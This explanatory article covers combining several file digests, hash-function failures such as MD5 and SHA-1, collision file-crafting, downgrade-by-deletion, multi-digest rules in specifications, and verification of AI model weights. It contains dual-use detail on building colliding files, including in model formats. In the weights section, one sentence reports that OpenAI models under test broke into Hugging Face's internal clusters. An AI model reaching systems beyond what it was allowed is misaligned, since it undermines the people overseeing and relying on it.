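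The attacker then adds a trial block and computes 2^t results for each function. Any F result can be paired with any G result, so about 2 × 2^t evaluations give 2^(2t) combinations, and the attacker looks for one whose XOR equals the target. A larger structure takes more work to build but shortens this search. The best balance is at t = n/6, where the attack takes about 2^(5n/6) work, whereas a good n-bit function should require 2^n.

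Dinur's method reduces this to 2^(2n/3) for a pair of Merkle–Damgård functions, and Bao and colleagues list a later attack of about 2^(11n/18). All these figures assume very long files. For the XOR of SHA-512 and Whirlpool, two functions that Gentoo once listed side by side, Dinur accounts for the limits on file length and estimates 2^440 work, compared with 2^512 for either function alone. Nobody can do 2^440 work, so the loss is theoretical.

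XOR performs better against collisions. Hoch and Shamir proved that, in their idealised model, the XOR of two independent hash functions has the full collision strength of an n-bit digest, even if both compression functions are weak. For public file digests, though, storing the XOR instead of both digests saves only a few dozen bytes and loses the guarantee that comes from storing both.

The table compares the different forms. Unless it names particular functions, it assumes two independent iterated functions with n-bit digests and n-bit states.

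| Form | Guarantee | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| F(M)‖G(M), or a list in which every digest must match | At least as strong as the stronger function | Collisions: about (n/2) × 2^(n/2). Preimages: about 2^n. Second preimages: 2^(25n/34), for extremely long files |
| MD5 and SHA-1, both required | At least as strong as the stronger function | Collisions: about 2^67 |
| MD5, CRC32 and file size, all required | At least as strong as MD5 | Collisions: about 2^21 |
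| F(M)‖G(F(M)‖M) | Collision-resistant if either function is | Collisions: about (n/2) × 2^(n/2) |
| G(F(M)) | Collision-resistant if both functions are | Any collision in F |
| F(M) ⊕ G(M) | None for related functions. About 2^(n/2) against collisions for independent functions in an idealised model | Collisions: about 2^(n/2). Preimages: 2^(11n/18), for extremely long files |

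## How hash functions have failed, and how much warning they gave

A second digest is most useful if the first function fails before its users can replace it. Cryptanalysts have broken MD5 and SHA-1, two of the functions that publishers list most often. Both times, a public warning came more than ten years before anyone produced a collision.

| Year | Function | Event | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | MD5 | Collisions in the compression function only | Practical |
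| 2004 | MD5 | First collision | 2^40 |
| 2005 | SHA-1 | First attack on the full function, on paper | 2^69 |
| 2007 | MD5 | First chosen-prefix collision | 2^49 |
| 2008 | MD5 | Forged certificate authority | About a day on 215 game consoles |
| 2009 | MD5 | Best collision attacks to date | 2^16, or 2^39 with chosen prefixes |
| 2012 | MD5 | Discovery of the Flame malware | About 2^49 or more (estimated) |
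| 2013 | SHA-1 | Better attacks, on paper | 2^61, or 2^77 with chosen prefixes |
| 2017 | SHA-1 | First collision | 2^63 on graphics processors |
| 2020 | SHA-1 | First chosen-prefix collision | 2^63.4, or about US$45,000 |

### MD5

In 1993, a year after Rivest published MD5, Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found collisions in its compression function. Their method needed two different starting states, and MD5 always starts from the same one, so they could not make two colliding files. But the usual argument that an iterated hash function resists collisions assumes that its compression function does too, and MD5's did not. Stevens writes in *A Survey of Chosen-Prefix Collision Attacks* that this should have been an important warning against the wide adoption of MD5 that followed.

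Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published the first MD5 collision in 2004, a pair of random-looking 128-byte files. Until then, the best known way to find a collision was a generic attack needing 2^64 operations. Theirs needed about 2^40, 16 million times fewer. Anyone who had tracked only the number of operations, and not the flaw in MD5's compression function, would have had no warning. By 2009, further improvements had reduced the number to 2^16, which takes an ordinary computer well under a second.

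The early collisions seemed to pose little danger because the two files could differ only in bytes over which the attacker had little control. Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger removed this limit in 2007 with the first chosen-prefix attack.

### The forged certificate of 2008

In 2008, a commercial certificate authority that all major browsers trusted was still signing MD5 digests. Researchers prepared two certificates with the same digest, one for an ordinary website and one that made its holder a certificate authority. They bought the ordinary one and copied its signature onto the other.

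The authority itself filled in the serial number and the validity period, so the researchers had to predict both before computing the collision. The validity period always began six seconds after the request. Serial numbers ran in sequence, and weekend demand was steady enough that the researchers could estimate on a Friday what the number would be on Monday. They computed the collision over the weekend on a cluster of 215 PlayStation 3 consoles, then bought more certificates to raise the serial number to the predicted value. On one attempt another customer took the number moments before them, but they succeeded on the fourth weekend.

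With the forged certificate they could have impersonated any secure website, even one whose own certificate used SHA-256. They had given it an expiry date in the past to prevent abuse. Certificate authorities soon dropped MD5, and industry rules now require at least 64 unpredictable bits in each serial number, so that an applicant can't predict exactly what the authority will sign.

A signature over a SHA-1 digest, alone or together with an MD5 digest, would have defeated this attack, because nobody could find SHA-1 collisions in 2008.

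### Flame

Microsoft changed its rules for certificate authorities in 2009 in response to the forgery, but one of its own licensing services kept issuing certificates signed with MD5. In 2012, security researchers discovered Flame, espionage malware aimed at selected computers in the Middle East. Flame posed as Microsoft's update server on local networks and delivered itself as a Windows update with a valid signature.

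Its makers had obtained a routine licensing certificate from Microsoft. Windows XP would have accepted an update signed with any such certificate, but Windows Vista and Windows 7 rejected such updates because of a special field in the certificate. An MD5 collision let the makers move the signature from their certificate to one in which Windows ignored that field.

Stevens reconstructed the missing half of the collision from the one certificate that survived. The attackers had used an unpublished chosen-prefix method. The least demanding version consistent with the evidence took about 2^49.3 work, roughly a thousand times as much as the best published attack. The attackers were therefore not ahead of academic cryptanalysts in efficiency, but they had developed a working attack in secret, and Flame may have been spreading since 2007. A published attack shows that a function is unsafe by that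 date, but attackers may have been able to break it earlier.

### SHA-1

SHA-1 follows the pattern of MD5 and its predecessor MD4, and the same team found an attack on it. Earlier cryptanalysts had simplified the function by treating its additions as XORs. This was enough to break SHA-0, its first version, but SHA-1 has an extra rotation that spreads differences between two files more widely. In 2005, Wang and colleagues dropped the simplification for the first 10 to 15 of the 80 steps. They could then connect any starting difference to the most favorable pattern for the remaining steps, which gave an attack on the full function that would take 2^69 hash computations.

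Later estimates were unreliable. A 2009 paper put the work needed for a collision at 2^52 hash computations, but it was later withdrawn. A 2013 estimate of 2^61 held up. The first actual collision followed in 2017 and led to the change in Git. The work it took looks higher in the table because it is measured in hash computations on graphics processors, which run plain SHA-1 more efficiently than they run the attack.

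Leurent and Peyrin produced the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 in 2020, using 900 graphics processors for two months. They paid US$75,000, partly because rental prices were high and they lost time on preparation. They estimated that a repeat would cost US$45,000. They used the collision to make two PGP keys, one in a victim's name and one in the attacker's. Anyone who checked the attacker's identity and signed the attacker's key would unknowingly have vouched for the key in the victim's name too.

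Many users kept using SHA-1 even though they had plenty of time to replace it. NIST deprecated it in 2011 and barred it from digital signatures at the end of 2013. In 2020, the older branch of GPG still used it by default to certify keys. For MD5 and SHA-1, a second digest would mainly have protected people who kept using either function long after cryptographers had advised against it.

### How a collision becomes two useful files

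To turn a few colliding blocks into a harmless file and a harmful one, the attacker relies on the file format.

With an ordinary collision, both files contain both pieces of content, and the differing bytes select which one the reader sees. The JPEG image format is a good example, because a JPEG file can contain comments, and each comment starts with its length:

1. The attacker places a comment's length field where the two colliding blocks differ. In one of Stevens's examples the length is 2,650 bytes in one file and 35,418 in the other.
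2. A first image comes right after the end of the short comment, and a second image comes after the end of the long one.
3. In the file with the short comment, the viewer reaches the first image, displays it and ignores the rest. In the other file, the long comment covers the first image, so the viewer skips it and displays the second.

The weakness of the method is that anyone who inspects either file closely can find the hidden content.

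A chosen-prefix collision avoids this, because each file holds only its own content, followed by the colliding bytes. The attacker needs somewhere to put those bytes. Common operating systems ignore data after the end of a program, so an attacker can give any two programs the same MD5 digest by adding bytes to both. In a PDF, the bytes can go in an image that no page displays. In 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger used this method to make 12 PDFs with the same MD5 digest, each naming a different winner of the 2008 US presidential election, and published the digest as that of their prediction.

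Attackers can sometimes reuse an existing collision. Ange Albertini prepared one that covers only the opening bytes of files in four formats. His program uses it to convert any PNG image, PDF, MP4 video and Windows program into four files with the same MD5 digest.

The demonstrations in Stevens's survey also include Word and PostScript documents, but none uses pickle, ZIP, safetensors or GGUF, which are common formats for AI models. The layouts of these formats suggest that forgers could use them too. Python stops reading a pickle, its format for saved objects, at an end marker, so extra bytes could follow as they do in a program. A ZIP archive may end with a comment, which could also hold extra bytes. Safetensors, which stores only numbers and a description of them, allows no unused space, but the colliding bytes could be the values of an array that the model never uses. GGUF files also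 end with arrays of numbers, so the same approach should work there.

### Why old MD5 digests still resist outsiders

All these attacks require someone to prepare both files together. An outsider needs a second preimage, but MD5 has held up much better against that. In a master's thesis, Degan (2012) described a preimage attack on full MD5 that takes 2^121.3 work instead of 2^128. The attack would take about 10^17 years on a cluster computing a trillion digests a second. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) improved the preimage attack on full MD5 again in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*, so Degan's 2^121.3 is best read as an upper limit.

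For very large files, Kelsey and Schneier's generic method takes less work than Degan's attack. Against a one-terabyte file, it needs about 2^94 operations, or roughly 600 million years on the same cluster. If an honest publisher posted an MD5 digest in 2003 and the digest is genuine, a file that matches it today is almost certainly the original.

People have both overestimated and underestimated the threat from collisions by confusing them with second preimages. In 2005, an Australian court dismissed a speeding case because the prosecutor couldn't show that nobody had tampered with a camera image protected by MD5. Changing an existing image without changing its digest would have required a second preimage, so the new collisions gave little reason to doubt the image. According to Stevens, SWGDE's position on MD5 makes the opposite mistake, because it overlooks that a suspect can create colliding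 files before the police seize the disk.

### SHA-2 in 2026

SHA-256 mixes each block into its state in 64 steps, and SHA-512 uses 80. Cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer steps and measure their progress by how many steps they can break. For years this progress was slow. *Practical Collision on SHA-512* (Li, 2025) reports that practical collisions on SHA-256 reached 27 steps in 2011, 28 in 2013 and 31 in 2024. The best theoretical attack had stayed at 31 steps since 2013.

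*Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) extended the theoretical attack by six steps. Three months later, *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported the first practical collisions on 35 steps of both SHA-256 and SHA-512.

Each step takes in one word of data. The first 16 words come directly from the block, and the function computes the rest from them. To get a collision, the attacker needs two blocks that differ in a few words whose effects cancel out. In the 35-step attack, words 4 to 8, 12, 13, 20 and 22 differ, counting from zero. Words 23 to 34 are identical, so once the differences have cancelled, the match lasts through the final step. Shifting the pattern one place later adds a step to the attack, but it also moves more of the differences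 past the 16 words that the attacker can choose, where the cancellation depends on luck.

With the pattern shifted by three places, that luck was at first too improbable for a 38-step attack. In June, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found better patterns and reached 38 steps on both functions in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*. They could go no further on SHA-256, but they reached 39 steps on SHA-512, whose longer digest means an attack can take more work and still beat the generic one.

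Preimage attacks have also advanced. Guo and colleagues attacked 47 steps of SHA-256 and 51 of SHA-512, the first theoretical progress on SHA-2 preimages in a decade. Wain (2026) carried out attacks on much shorter versions in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*. One example is a 55-byte message whose digest after 20 steps equals the full SHA-256 digest of "abc".

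| Function | Attack | Steps | Work | Generic work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | Collision | 35 of 64 | Practical | 2^128 |
| SHA-256 | Collision | 36 of 64 | 2^58.1 | 2^128 |
| SHA-256 | Collision | 38 of 64 | 2^104.3 | 2^128 |
| SHA-256 | Preimage | 20 of 64 | 2^46.6 | 2^256 |
| SHA-256 | Preimage | 47 of 64 | 2^255.6 | 2^256 |
| SHA-512 | Collision | 35 of 80 | Practical | 2^256 |
| SHA-512 | Collision | 39 of 80 | 2^178 | 2^256 |

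The 47-step preimage attack is a record in a narrow sense, because it saves only about a quarter of the work of trying messages blindly. The collision results matter more. A 36-step collision now takes fewer operations than the SHA-1 collisions that people have already computed, and the best theoretical collision attack is 26 steps short of the full function.

It's hard to say how long that 26-step margin will last. After 12 years without change, the theoretical record advanced by seven steps in a few months, but each additional step makes the present method need much more computation. Going from 36 to 38 steps multiplied the work by about 2^46. A full break would probably need a new idea, as SHA-1's did in 2005, and nobody can predict when one will come. There was also an earlier warning sign in 2011, when Biryukov, Lamberger and colleagues used a practical amount of computation to find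 sets of related inputs to 47 steps of SHA-256's compression function whose output differences cancel. This doesn't give a collision between two files, but they concluded that in this setting SHA-256 has a much smaller margin than most finalists in the competition that produced SHA-3.

### Cryptanalysis by AI

AI systems have begun to find new attacks, so the past pace of progress could be a poor guide to the future. The most relevant published work on hashing is *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Wang, whose team broke MD5. The researchers gave AI agents exact targets and computing resources, and the agents derived the attacks and wrote the code with only occasional hints. The 13 results cost less than US$1,000 in model use, excluding the computation for the attacks themselves.

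The best known of them is a collision on six rounds of a small version of Keccak, the function behind SHA-3. The designers' public challenge for this version had been open for 15 years. The agents' attack takes about 2^49.5 work, compared with 2^80 for a generic search. SHA-3 itself has a larger state and 24 rounds. All 13 results concern weakened functions, either Keccak with few rounds or hashing built on the cipher AES-128 with fewer than its ten rounds.

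The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) describes two other AI-found attacks that Anthropic published in July 2026, neither of them on a hash function. One recovers keys for a small test version of the signature scheme HAWK, and the other speeds up an attack on seven rounds of AES-128. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) thought the failure to find a stronger attack on AES was perhaps more significant than the attack itself. He helped design BLAKE2 and BLAKE3, so he knows the field well but has some stake in the answer. His article predates the Keccak results, which show that agents can beat human records on reduced versions of Keccak at very low cost.

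In December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged agencies to upgrade their cryptography, citing discoveries by AI companies. It and two other US bodies also said that recent AI advances pose no immediate and widespread threat to cryptographic systems, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The discovery behind the warning is secret, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, and the coverage is about encryption rather than hashing, so it provides little evidence for or against the security of SHA-256.

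No published attack, by people or AI, works against full SHA-256 or full SHA-3. Anyone could easily check a claimed collision in either by hashing the two files. A claim made without the files needs the same scrutiny as the 2^52 estimate for SHA-1.

### Choosing a function of a different design

A second function protects against a breakthrough on the first one only if the same breakthrough doesn't apply to both. Many commonly listed functions are close relatives:

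| Function | Design | Closest relatives here |
|---|---|---|
| MD5 and SHA-1 | Iterated, with additions, rotations and bitwise logic in the style of MD4 | Each other, then SHA-2 |
| SHA-256 and SHA-512 | The same general plan with stronger mixing. SHA-512 uses 64-bit words instead of 32-bit words | Each other, then SHA-1 |
| BLAKE2 | Iterated, with a core adapted from the stream cipher ChaCha | BLAKE3 |
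| BLAKE3 | BLAKE2's core with fewer rounds, arranged in a tree | BLAKE2 |
| SHA-3 | A sponge, which stirs data into one large state using bitwise logic and no additions | None |

The 2026 papers support Górny's view that SHA-256 and SHA-512 would probably fail together. The same pattern of differences produced practical collisions in 35-step versions of both, and the 38-step attack also worked on both. SHA-1, SHA-256 and RIPEMD-160, which Gentoo chose in 2008, are less varied than their names suggest because all three descend from MD4.

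BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 differ moderately from SHA-2. Like SHA-2, they combine additions, rotations and XORs, and Guo and colleagues built their search tool for designs of that general kind. But the new collision attacks on SHA-2 depend on how it computes later message words from the first 16. The BLAKE functions reuse the same 16 words in a different order each round, so those attacks would not apply directly. SHA-3 differs more, since it uses neither additions nor this expansion of message words.

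If someone found a fast way to make SHA-256 collisions, a forger would still need about 2^128 work to also match a BLAKE3 or SHA3-256 digest. SHA-3 is less likely than BLAKE3 to share SHA-256's weakness, but Müller's and Górny's tests showed that it is slow in software. For files of many gigabytes, BLAKE3 provides most of the variety in design with much less computation. Adding BLAKE2 to BLAKE3, or SHA-512 to SHA-256, adds little variety.

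## What software does with several digests

A record that lists both an MD5 and a SHA-256 digest can be as strong as SHA-256 or as weak as MD5, depending on how the downloader's software checks them. The publisher often doesn't control that software.

### Three rules and their costs

Suppose a file has several digests, and matching each of them with a different file would take an attacker a certain amount of work.

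If software requires all the digests to match, an attacker has to match even the hardest one. The robustness proof shows that this takes at least as much work as attacking the strongest function alone. Joux's attack shows that it doesn't take much more for ordinary iterated functions.

If software accepts a file when any one of its digests matches, an attacker only has to defeat the weakest function. An extra digest then never makes the file safer, and it makes the file less safe if its function is weaker than the existing ones. Even without an attacker, adding a CRC32 checksum to a SHA-256 digest lets through the few random corruptions that CRC32 misses, which SHA-256 alone would have caught.

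If the software checks only the strongest digest still in the list, meaning the one its developers ranked highest, the attacker has to match that one. If someone breaks SHA-512 while SHA-256 remains sound, software that ranks SHA-512 first will keep checking the broken function until an update changes the ranking. A second digest then doesn't protect against a sudden break, although that protection is a main reason for storing one.

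A program's author might use a chosen-prefix collision to prepare a harmless version and a harmful version with the same MD5 digest. Reviewers approve the harmless version and record its MD5 and SHA-256 digests. Later the author puts the harmful version on a mirror, and a user downloads it. The file matches the recorded MD5 digest but not the SHA-256 digest. Software that requires every digest to match, or checks only the strongest, rejects the file, but software that accepts any match installs it.

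The table shows how much work this attack takes, and how much work an outsider must do to match a file that someone else made. The figures are based on the best published attacks on each function.

| Rule | Author who prepares both files | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| All must match | At least 2^128 | At least 2^256 |
| Any may match | 2^39 | Somewhat less than 2^128 |
| Only the strongest is checked | 2^128 | 2^256 |
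| Any of these rules, if the SHA-256 entry is missing and the software tolerates that | 2^39 | Somewhat less than 2^128 |

A cluster that computes a trillion digests a second would finish 2^39 in about half a second. The outsider's attack is infeasible in every row, so the choice of rule matters mainly when the attacker helped make the original file.

If software requires every digest to match, one wrong entry or faulty hash program blocks a good file, as Gentoo's Whirlpool bugs could have done. Accepting a file when any one digest matches avoids this, and it lets old and new programs use the same list even if they support different hash functions.

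### Downgrade by deletion

An attacker can create the situation in the last row of the table by removing the SHA-256 entry and leaving the MD5 entry. This works under all three rules if the software accepts a list without SHA-256.

Anyone who can edit an unsigned list of digests could replace them all, but removing one is harder to notice. Replacement can produce contradictory digests, which quickly revealed the attack on Linux Mint. An attacker with a prepared MD5 collision can leave the genuine MD5 digest on the page, where it agrees with every other copy, and remove another digest without many users noticing.

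Signing digests doesn't always prevent their deletion. If a publisher signs its MD5 and SHA-256 lists separately, an intruder can't forge either but can withhold the SHA-256 list. The publisher can prevent this by covering both lists with a single signature. The intruder might still deliver an old signed list from before the publisher added SHA-256. The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, guards against such replays with version numbers and expiry dates in its signed metadata. Other formats can reuse that protection, as Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1* does for software tools.

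Sometimes an attacker can add digests to a file's list but not remove any. If the software requires every digest to match, a false one can only make it reject a good file. If one match is enough, the attacker can add the digest of a harmful file, and the software will accept that file. Software that checks only the strongest digest is also vulnerable, because it will use a false SHA-512 digest instead of a genuine SHA-256 one.

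A signature over the whole list stops an attacker from deleting or adding digests, but it doesn't help if the software accepts a file that matches any one of them. In the example above, the harmful program matches the genuine MD5 digest, which the publisher signed.

### Six specifications

The in-toto format, which the model-signing software uses, can hold a set of several digests for one file. Under version 1.0 of in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, two sets match if any of their digests match, and they don't match if they have no algorithm in common. The producer and the consumer must agree on which algorithms are acceptable. Because one matching digest is enough, an MD5 entry is harmless only if the consumer's software doesn't accept MD5. In-toto's Go library still includes MD5 and SHA-1 in its list of named algorithms.

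A user raised a problem with this rule in an issue on GitHub. Suppose a file matches the SHA-1 digest in a statement but not the SHA-256 digest. A program that can check only SHA-1 accepts the file, while one that can check only SHA-256 rejects it. A program that can check both also accepts it, because one match is enough.

The issue also mentions in-toto's design principle that ignoring a field should never turn a rejection into an acceptance. Accepting any match satisfies this principle, because ignoring a digest only removes a chance to match. Requiring all digests to match satisfies it only if the software treats a digest it can't check as a failure. Otherwise, software that doesn't support SHA-256 might skip that digest and accept a file that should fail.

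The Python package installer pip also accepts any match, but mostly for a different purpose. A Python package often comes as several archives, such as its source code and compiled versions for different computers. pip's *Secure installs* explains that users can list hashes for these alternative files so that the installer accepts any of them. The installer reports a mismatch only if none of the listed hashes match, according to a comment in its code that also appears in Debian's copy of an older version, *hashes.py*.

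If a user lists SHA-256 and SHA-512 digests of the same archive, pip accepts the archive when either one matches. This does little harm today because pip refuses MD5 and SHA-1 in its `--hash` option, but if someone broke SHA-256, the SHA-512 entry would not help. Listing alternative files also gives an outsider more targets, though 32 archives lower SHA-256's second-preimage strength by only five bits.

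Missing hashes are a greater concern. If any package in pip's list has a hash, pip requires one for every package, including dependencies. But an attacker who can edit the list could turn off checking by removing every hash. The `--require-hashes` option prevents this because the user sets it outside the list. Version 26.2 added `--no-require-hashes`, which makes pip check only the packages that have hashes. Under an old exception, a download address that contains an MD5 digest also satisfies the requirement, despite MD5's weakness.

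Web browsers check only the strongest digest. A web page often loads scripts from another company's server, and its author can include a digest of each script so that the browser will refuse an altered one. W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2026), a working draft of the standard for this, sets out the procedure:

1. Discard every entry whose algorithm the browser doesn't recognize. The draft requires support for SHA-256, SHA-384 and SHA-512.
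2. If no entries remain, accept the script.
3. Otherwise keep only the entries for the strongest algorithm in the list.
4. Accept the script if it matches any of those entries.

Several SHA-384 digests identify alternative versions of a script, while a SHA-384 and a SHA-512 digest are supposed to describe the same version. Faraone (2017) found the standard confusing about lists that mix algorithms. Under the current procedure, if an author lists a SHA-512 digest for one version and a SHA-384 digest for another, the browser ignores the SHA-384 digest and rejects the second version.

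Step 2 lets authors adopt a new hash function without breaking their pages in older browsers, but those browsers then load the script unchecked. It would also make retiring a function risky. If browsers dropped SHA-256, every page that listed only SHA-256 digests would lose its protection without warning to visitors. The draft's remedy is a header, Integrity-Policy, that lets a site tell the browser to block external scripts that have no digest the browser recognizes.

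HTTP, the protocol that delivers web pages and downloads, has no rule for what a receiver should do when only some of a file's digests are valid. Polli and Pardue's *RFC 9530* defines header fields in which a server can send digests. A server may send several to serve receivers with different capabilities, and a receiver may ignore any or all of them. During the review in 2023, Roman Danyliw asked what a receiver should do if it checks two digests and only one is valid. Lucas Pardue replied that the standard didn't specify what to do even when a single digest fails. He was also wary of implying that receivers must check every digest, since a hostile sender could waste a receiver's resources by listing many. At Danyliw's suggestion, Pardue agreed to wording that leaves the matter to the application or local policy.

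Polli and Pardue warn that a receiver is only as safe as the weakest algorithm it accepts, and that anyone who controls the connection can remove a digest or replace it. Their standard permits MD5, SHA-1 and CRC32c for detecting accidental corruption but forbids them where an attacker might be involved.

TUF's signed metadata can list several hashes for each file. The client downloads the file and verifies that its hashes match the metadata. The plural "hashes" implies that every hash must match, though this isn't explicit. According to early notes on a TUF client, kept in a code repository of the network scanner Nmap, the update ends with an error if a file "hashes incorrectly".

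BagIt, a format that libraries and archives use to store and transfer collections, is the strictest of the six. *BagIt* (Kunze, 2018) describes a folder called a bag, which contains the files and a separate manifest for each hash function, such as one for MD5 and one for SHA-512. A bag is valid only if every digest in every manifest matches. In an earlier draft by Kunze, a file needed to appear in only one of the manifests, so some files could have only an MD5 digest. Version 1.0 requires every manifest to list every file.

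BagIt still allows a whole manifest to be deleted. A later draft by Kunze presents it as an advantage that manifests with stronger hash functions can be added to an existing bag, since older software can still read the bag. But BagIt requires only one manifest. If a bag has both MD5 and SHA-512 manifests, and an attacker removes the SHA-512 manifest and any record of it elsewhere in the bag, software that accepts MD5 will still treat the bag as valid. An archive can prevent this by keeping a signed record of which manifests each bag should have.

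| Specification | Rule | Deciding wording | Can entries stand for alternative files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-toto statement 1.0 | Any may match | "matching if ANY of the fields match" | No, each file has its own set |
| pip hash-checking mode | Any may match | "Raise HashMismatch if none match" | Yes |
| W3C Subresource Integrity | Only the strongest | "choose the strongest hash function in the list" | Yes, if they use the same function |
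| HTTP Digest Fields, Polli and Pardue | Left to the application | "MAY ignore any or all digests" | No, each function has one digest |
| The Update Framework | All, by implication | The file's hashes must match the signed metadata | No |
| BagIt 1.0, Kunze | All must match | "every checksum in every payload manifest" | No |

A publisher who lists MD5 and SHA-256 digests can't assume that a downloader's software will check both. A tool that copies digests from one format to another can also change their meaning. For example, every digest listed for a file in a BagIt bag must match, but if someone copied those digests into an in-toto statement, one match would be enough.

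### The empty registers of CVE-2021-42299

Keeping two sets of digests can create a weakness even if both hash functions are sound. In 2021, the Google engineer Chris Fenner found such a flaw in Microsoft's Surface Pro 3 tablet. Google's *CVE-2021-42299* describes how the flaw let a tampered device pass as a healthy one.

Many computers have a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, which records what software the computer loads as it starts. The chip has a series of registers, and software can't simply write a value into one. It can only extend the register, which replaces the old value with a digest of that value and the new data:

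new value = H(old value ‖ H(data))

Later software can add to this record but can't erase an earlier entry. The chip can sign the register values, and a remote service can compare them with a log of everything the computer reports having loaded. Microsoft offered such a service, which issued health certificates for Windows computers.

A TPM can keep separate sets of registers, called banks, for different hash functions. On the Surface Pro 3, the SHA-1 and SHA-256 banks could both be active, but the firmware (the built-in software that runs first) extended only the SHA-1 registers, so the SHA-256 registers meant for it stayed at zero.

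An attacker with access to the device could start a different operating system and extend the empty registers with a false record of a normal Windows start. The TPM would then sign the false values, and Microsoft's service would issue a certificate. The attacker would not have to break SHA-256 or SHA-1, or steal a key.

The bank with the stronger hash function failed because the firmware's developers had not kept that bank up to date, so ranking the functions by strength would not have helped. A service that required both banks to agree with the log should have caught the deception, since the SHA-1 registers still held the true record of what the firmware had done.

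INCIBE's *CVE-2021-42299* (2021), an entry in a Spanish government database, gives the flaw a medium severity score of 5.6 out of 10. The Hacker News reported that the Surface Pro 4 and Surface Book seemed unaffected, but that computers from other makers with similar firmware might be vulnerable.

A list of file digests can leave some files with only a weak digest. Suppose an archive adds a SHA-256 column to a database of MD5 digests, but one of its upload programs continues to write only MD5. If the checking software skips blank fields, it checks that program's files with MD5 alone. Filling in the blanks later is risky, because an attacker may already have swapped a file. Every program that writes to the list has to write every required digest when the file first arrives, and the checking software has to treat a blank as an error.

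### A rule for designers

A data format for Taskcluster, Mozilla's build system, includes a rule that avoids most of these problems. Software that downloads a file should check every digest whose algorithm it recognizes and make sure that at least one of those algorithms is not deprecated. An attacker who deletes entries must then still match a digest from a currently acceptable algorithm. However, the format doesn't require any digests, so the protection depends on each program following the rule.

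Skipping unrecognized algorithms is convenient, but software that does this needs to require at least one hash it can check. An old design for Firefox's updater, described on a Mozilla wiki page, rejected an update if any recognized hash failed but skipped hash types it did not know. Without a further check, an update with only unknown types would pass.

A designer who controls both the list and the software can use a stricter rule:

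- The software, not the list, specifies the required algorithms, for example SHA-256 and BLAKE3.
- Each file must have exactly one digest for each required algorithm, and all of them must match.
- A missing, blank or duplicate entry causes verification to fail, as does an algorithm the software doesn't know.
- If a file has approved alternatives, the list gives each one its own entry with a full set of digests.
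- The designer publishes a plan, with dates, for adding and retiring algorithms.

The fixed set of algorithms also addresses Pardue's concern about wasted resources, because a hostile sender can't make the software run any others. The fixed set doesn't replace a signature on the list.

The rule's drawback is that old software rejects a list as soon as it contains a new algorithm, so the order of changes matters. Dates matter too, as Gentoo's long delay in removing SHA-256 shows. A plan for replacing SHA-1 with SHA-256 might look like this:

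| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | New software can check SHA-256 but requires only SHA-1 |
| April 2027 | The publisher lists both digests for every file, including old ones |
| July 2027 | The software requires both |
| January 2028 | The software requires only SHA-256 and treats SHA-1 as optional |
| April 2028 | The publisher removes the SHA-1 digests |

Between April and July 2027, an attacker can still delete the SHA-256 digest without causing a failure. This interval should therefore be as short as possible, given how quickly users update. The publisher should also compute the new digests for old files from copies it has reason to trust.

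## Checking model weights

The main model hubs and loaders give only one digest per file, so people who download a model rarely have to decide how many to check. The digest may come from SHA-256, MD5 or Git's variant of SHA-1, and some loaders check only the first eight characters of a SHA-256 digest.

### What hubs and loaders record

Hugging Face keeps every model in a Git repository. Each version has a commit ID, and each file has an object ID, which Git computes with its variant of SHA-1. Git handles very large files poorly, so the repository holds a small text file called a pointer in place of the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer contains the SHA-256 digest of the weight file.

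The real files are in separate storage, increasingly in a system called Xet. By July 2025, 500,000 repositories with 20 petabytes of data had joined the move to Xet, according to Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025). Xet splits files into chunks so that it can store a chunk shared by many models only once. It identifies chunks and files by hashes built on BLAKE3.

A file of weights in Xet has two strong digests, but users can easily check only the SHA-256 digest. Standard tools can't compute the Xet hash because it depends on where Xet cuts the file. Its text form is also unusual, because Hugging Face's *CAS API Documentation* forbids converting the bytes to hexadecimal in their normal order. Hugging Face's *Xet documentation* still requires anyone who uploads a file to the hub to commit a pointer containing the file's SHA-256 digest.

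Small files, such as configuration and code, have only the SHA-1 object ID. These are the files that can most directly change what a user's computer does, yet some tools don't check them at all. In one small download program, the manifest had an empty SHA-256 field for such files, and every check failed. The fix, *fix(model): skip sha256 check for non-LFS files in manifest pull*, made the program compare file sizes instead and skip the check if the size was also unknown. An attacker can easily change a configuration file without changing its size.

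Hugging Face's `hf cache verify` command checks a local copy of files from the hub. It lists the files the hub has for a revision, matches them with the local ones, then computes and compares their checksums (Hugging Face, 2025). It also has options to fail if files are missing or if there are extra ones, but both are off by default in the code Hugging Face published for the command.

`hf cache verify` gets the expected digests from the hub, so it detects damage or tampering only on the user's side. If an intruder changed both a model and the hub's record of it, the command would report a match. In July 2026 an intruder reached several of Hugging Face's internal clusters. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026) identifies the intruder as a group of OpenAI models under test.

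Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, divides a model into layers, such as the weights and the prompt template. Ollama's *manifest* (2025) describes a list of every layer's full SHA-256 digest, and the program stores each layer in a file named after its digest. However, the list comes from the same registry as the layers.

Meta has used MD5 for its Llama models. In *Running Llama on Linux*, Meta asks users to install the `md5sum` program before downloading Llama 3, and the download includes a file of MD5 digests called `checklist.chk`. Meta later added a separate command, `verify-download`, explaining in the change notes that writing large files can easily cause subtle corruption. MD5 is good enough to detect such corruption, and with a genuine copy of the checklist it would also prevent an outsider from substituting altered weights unnoticed.

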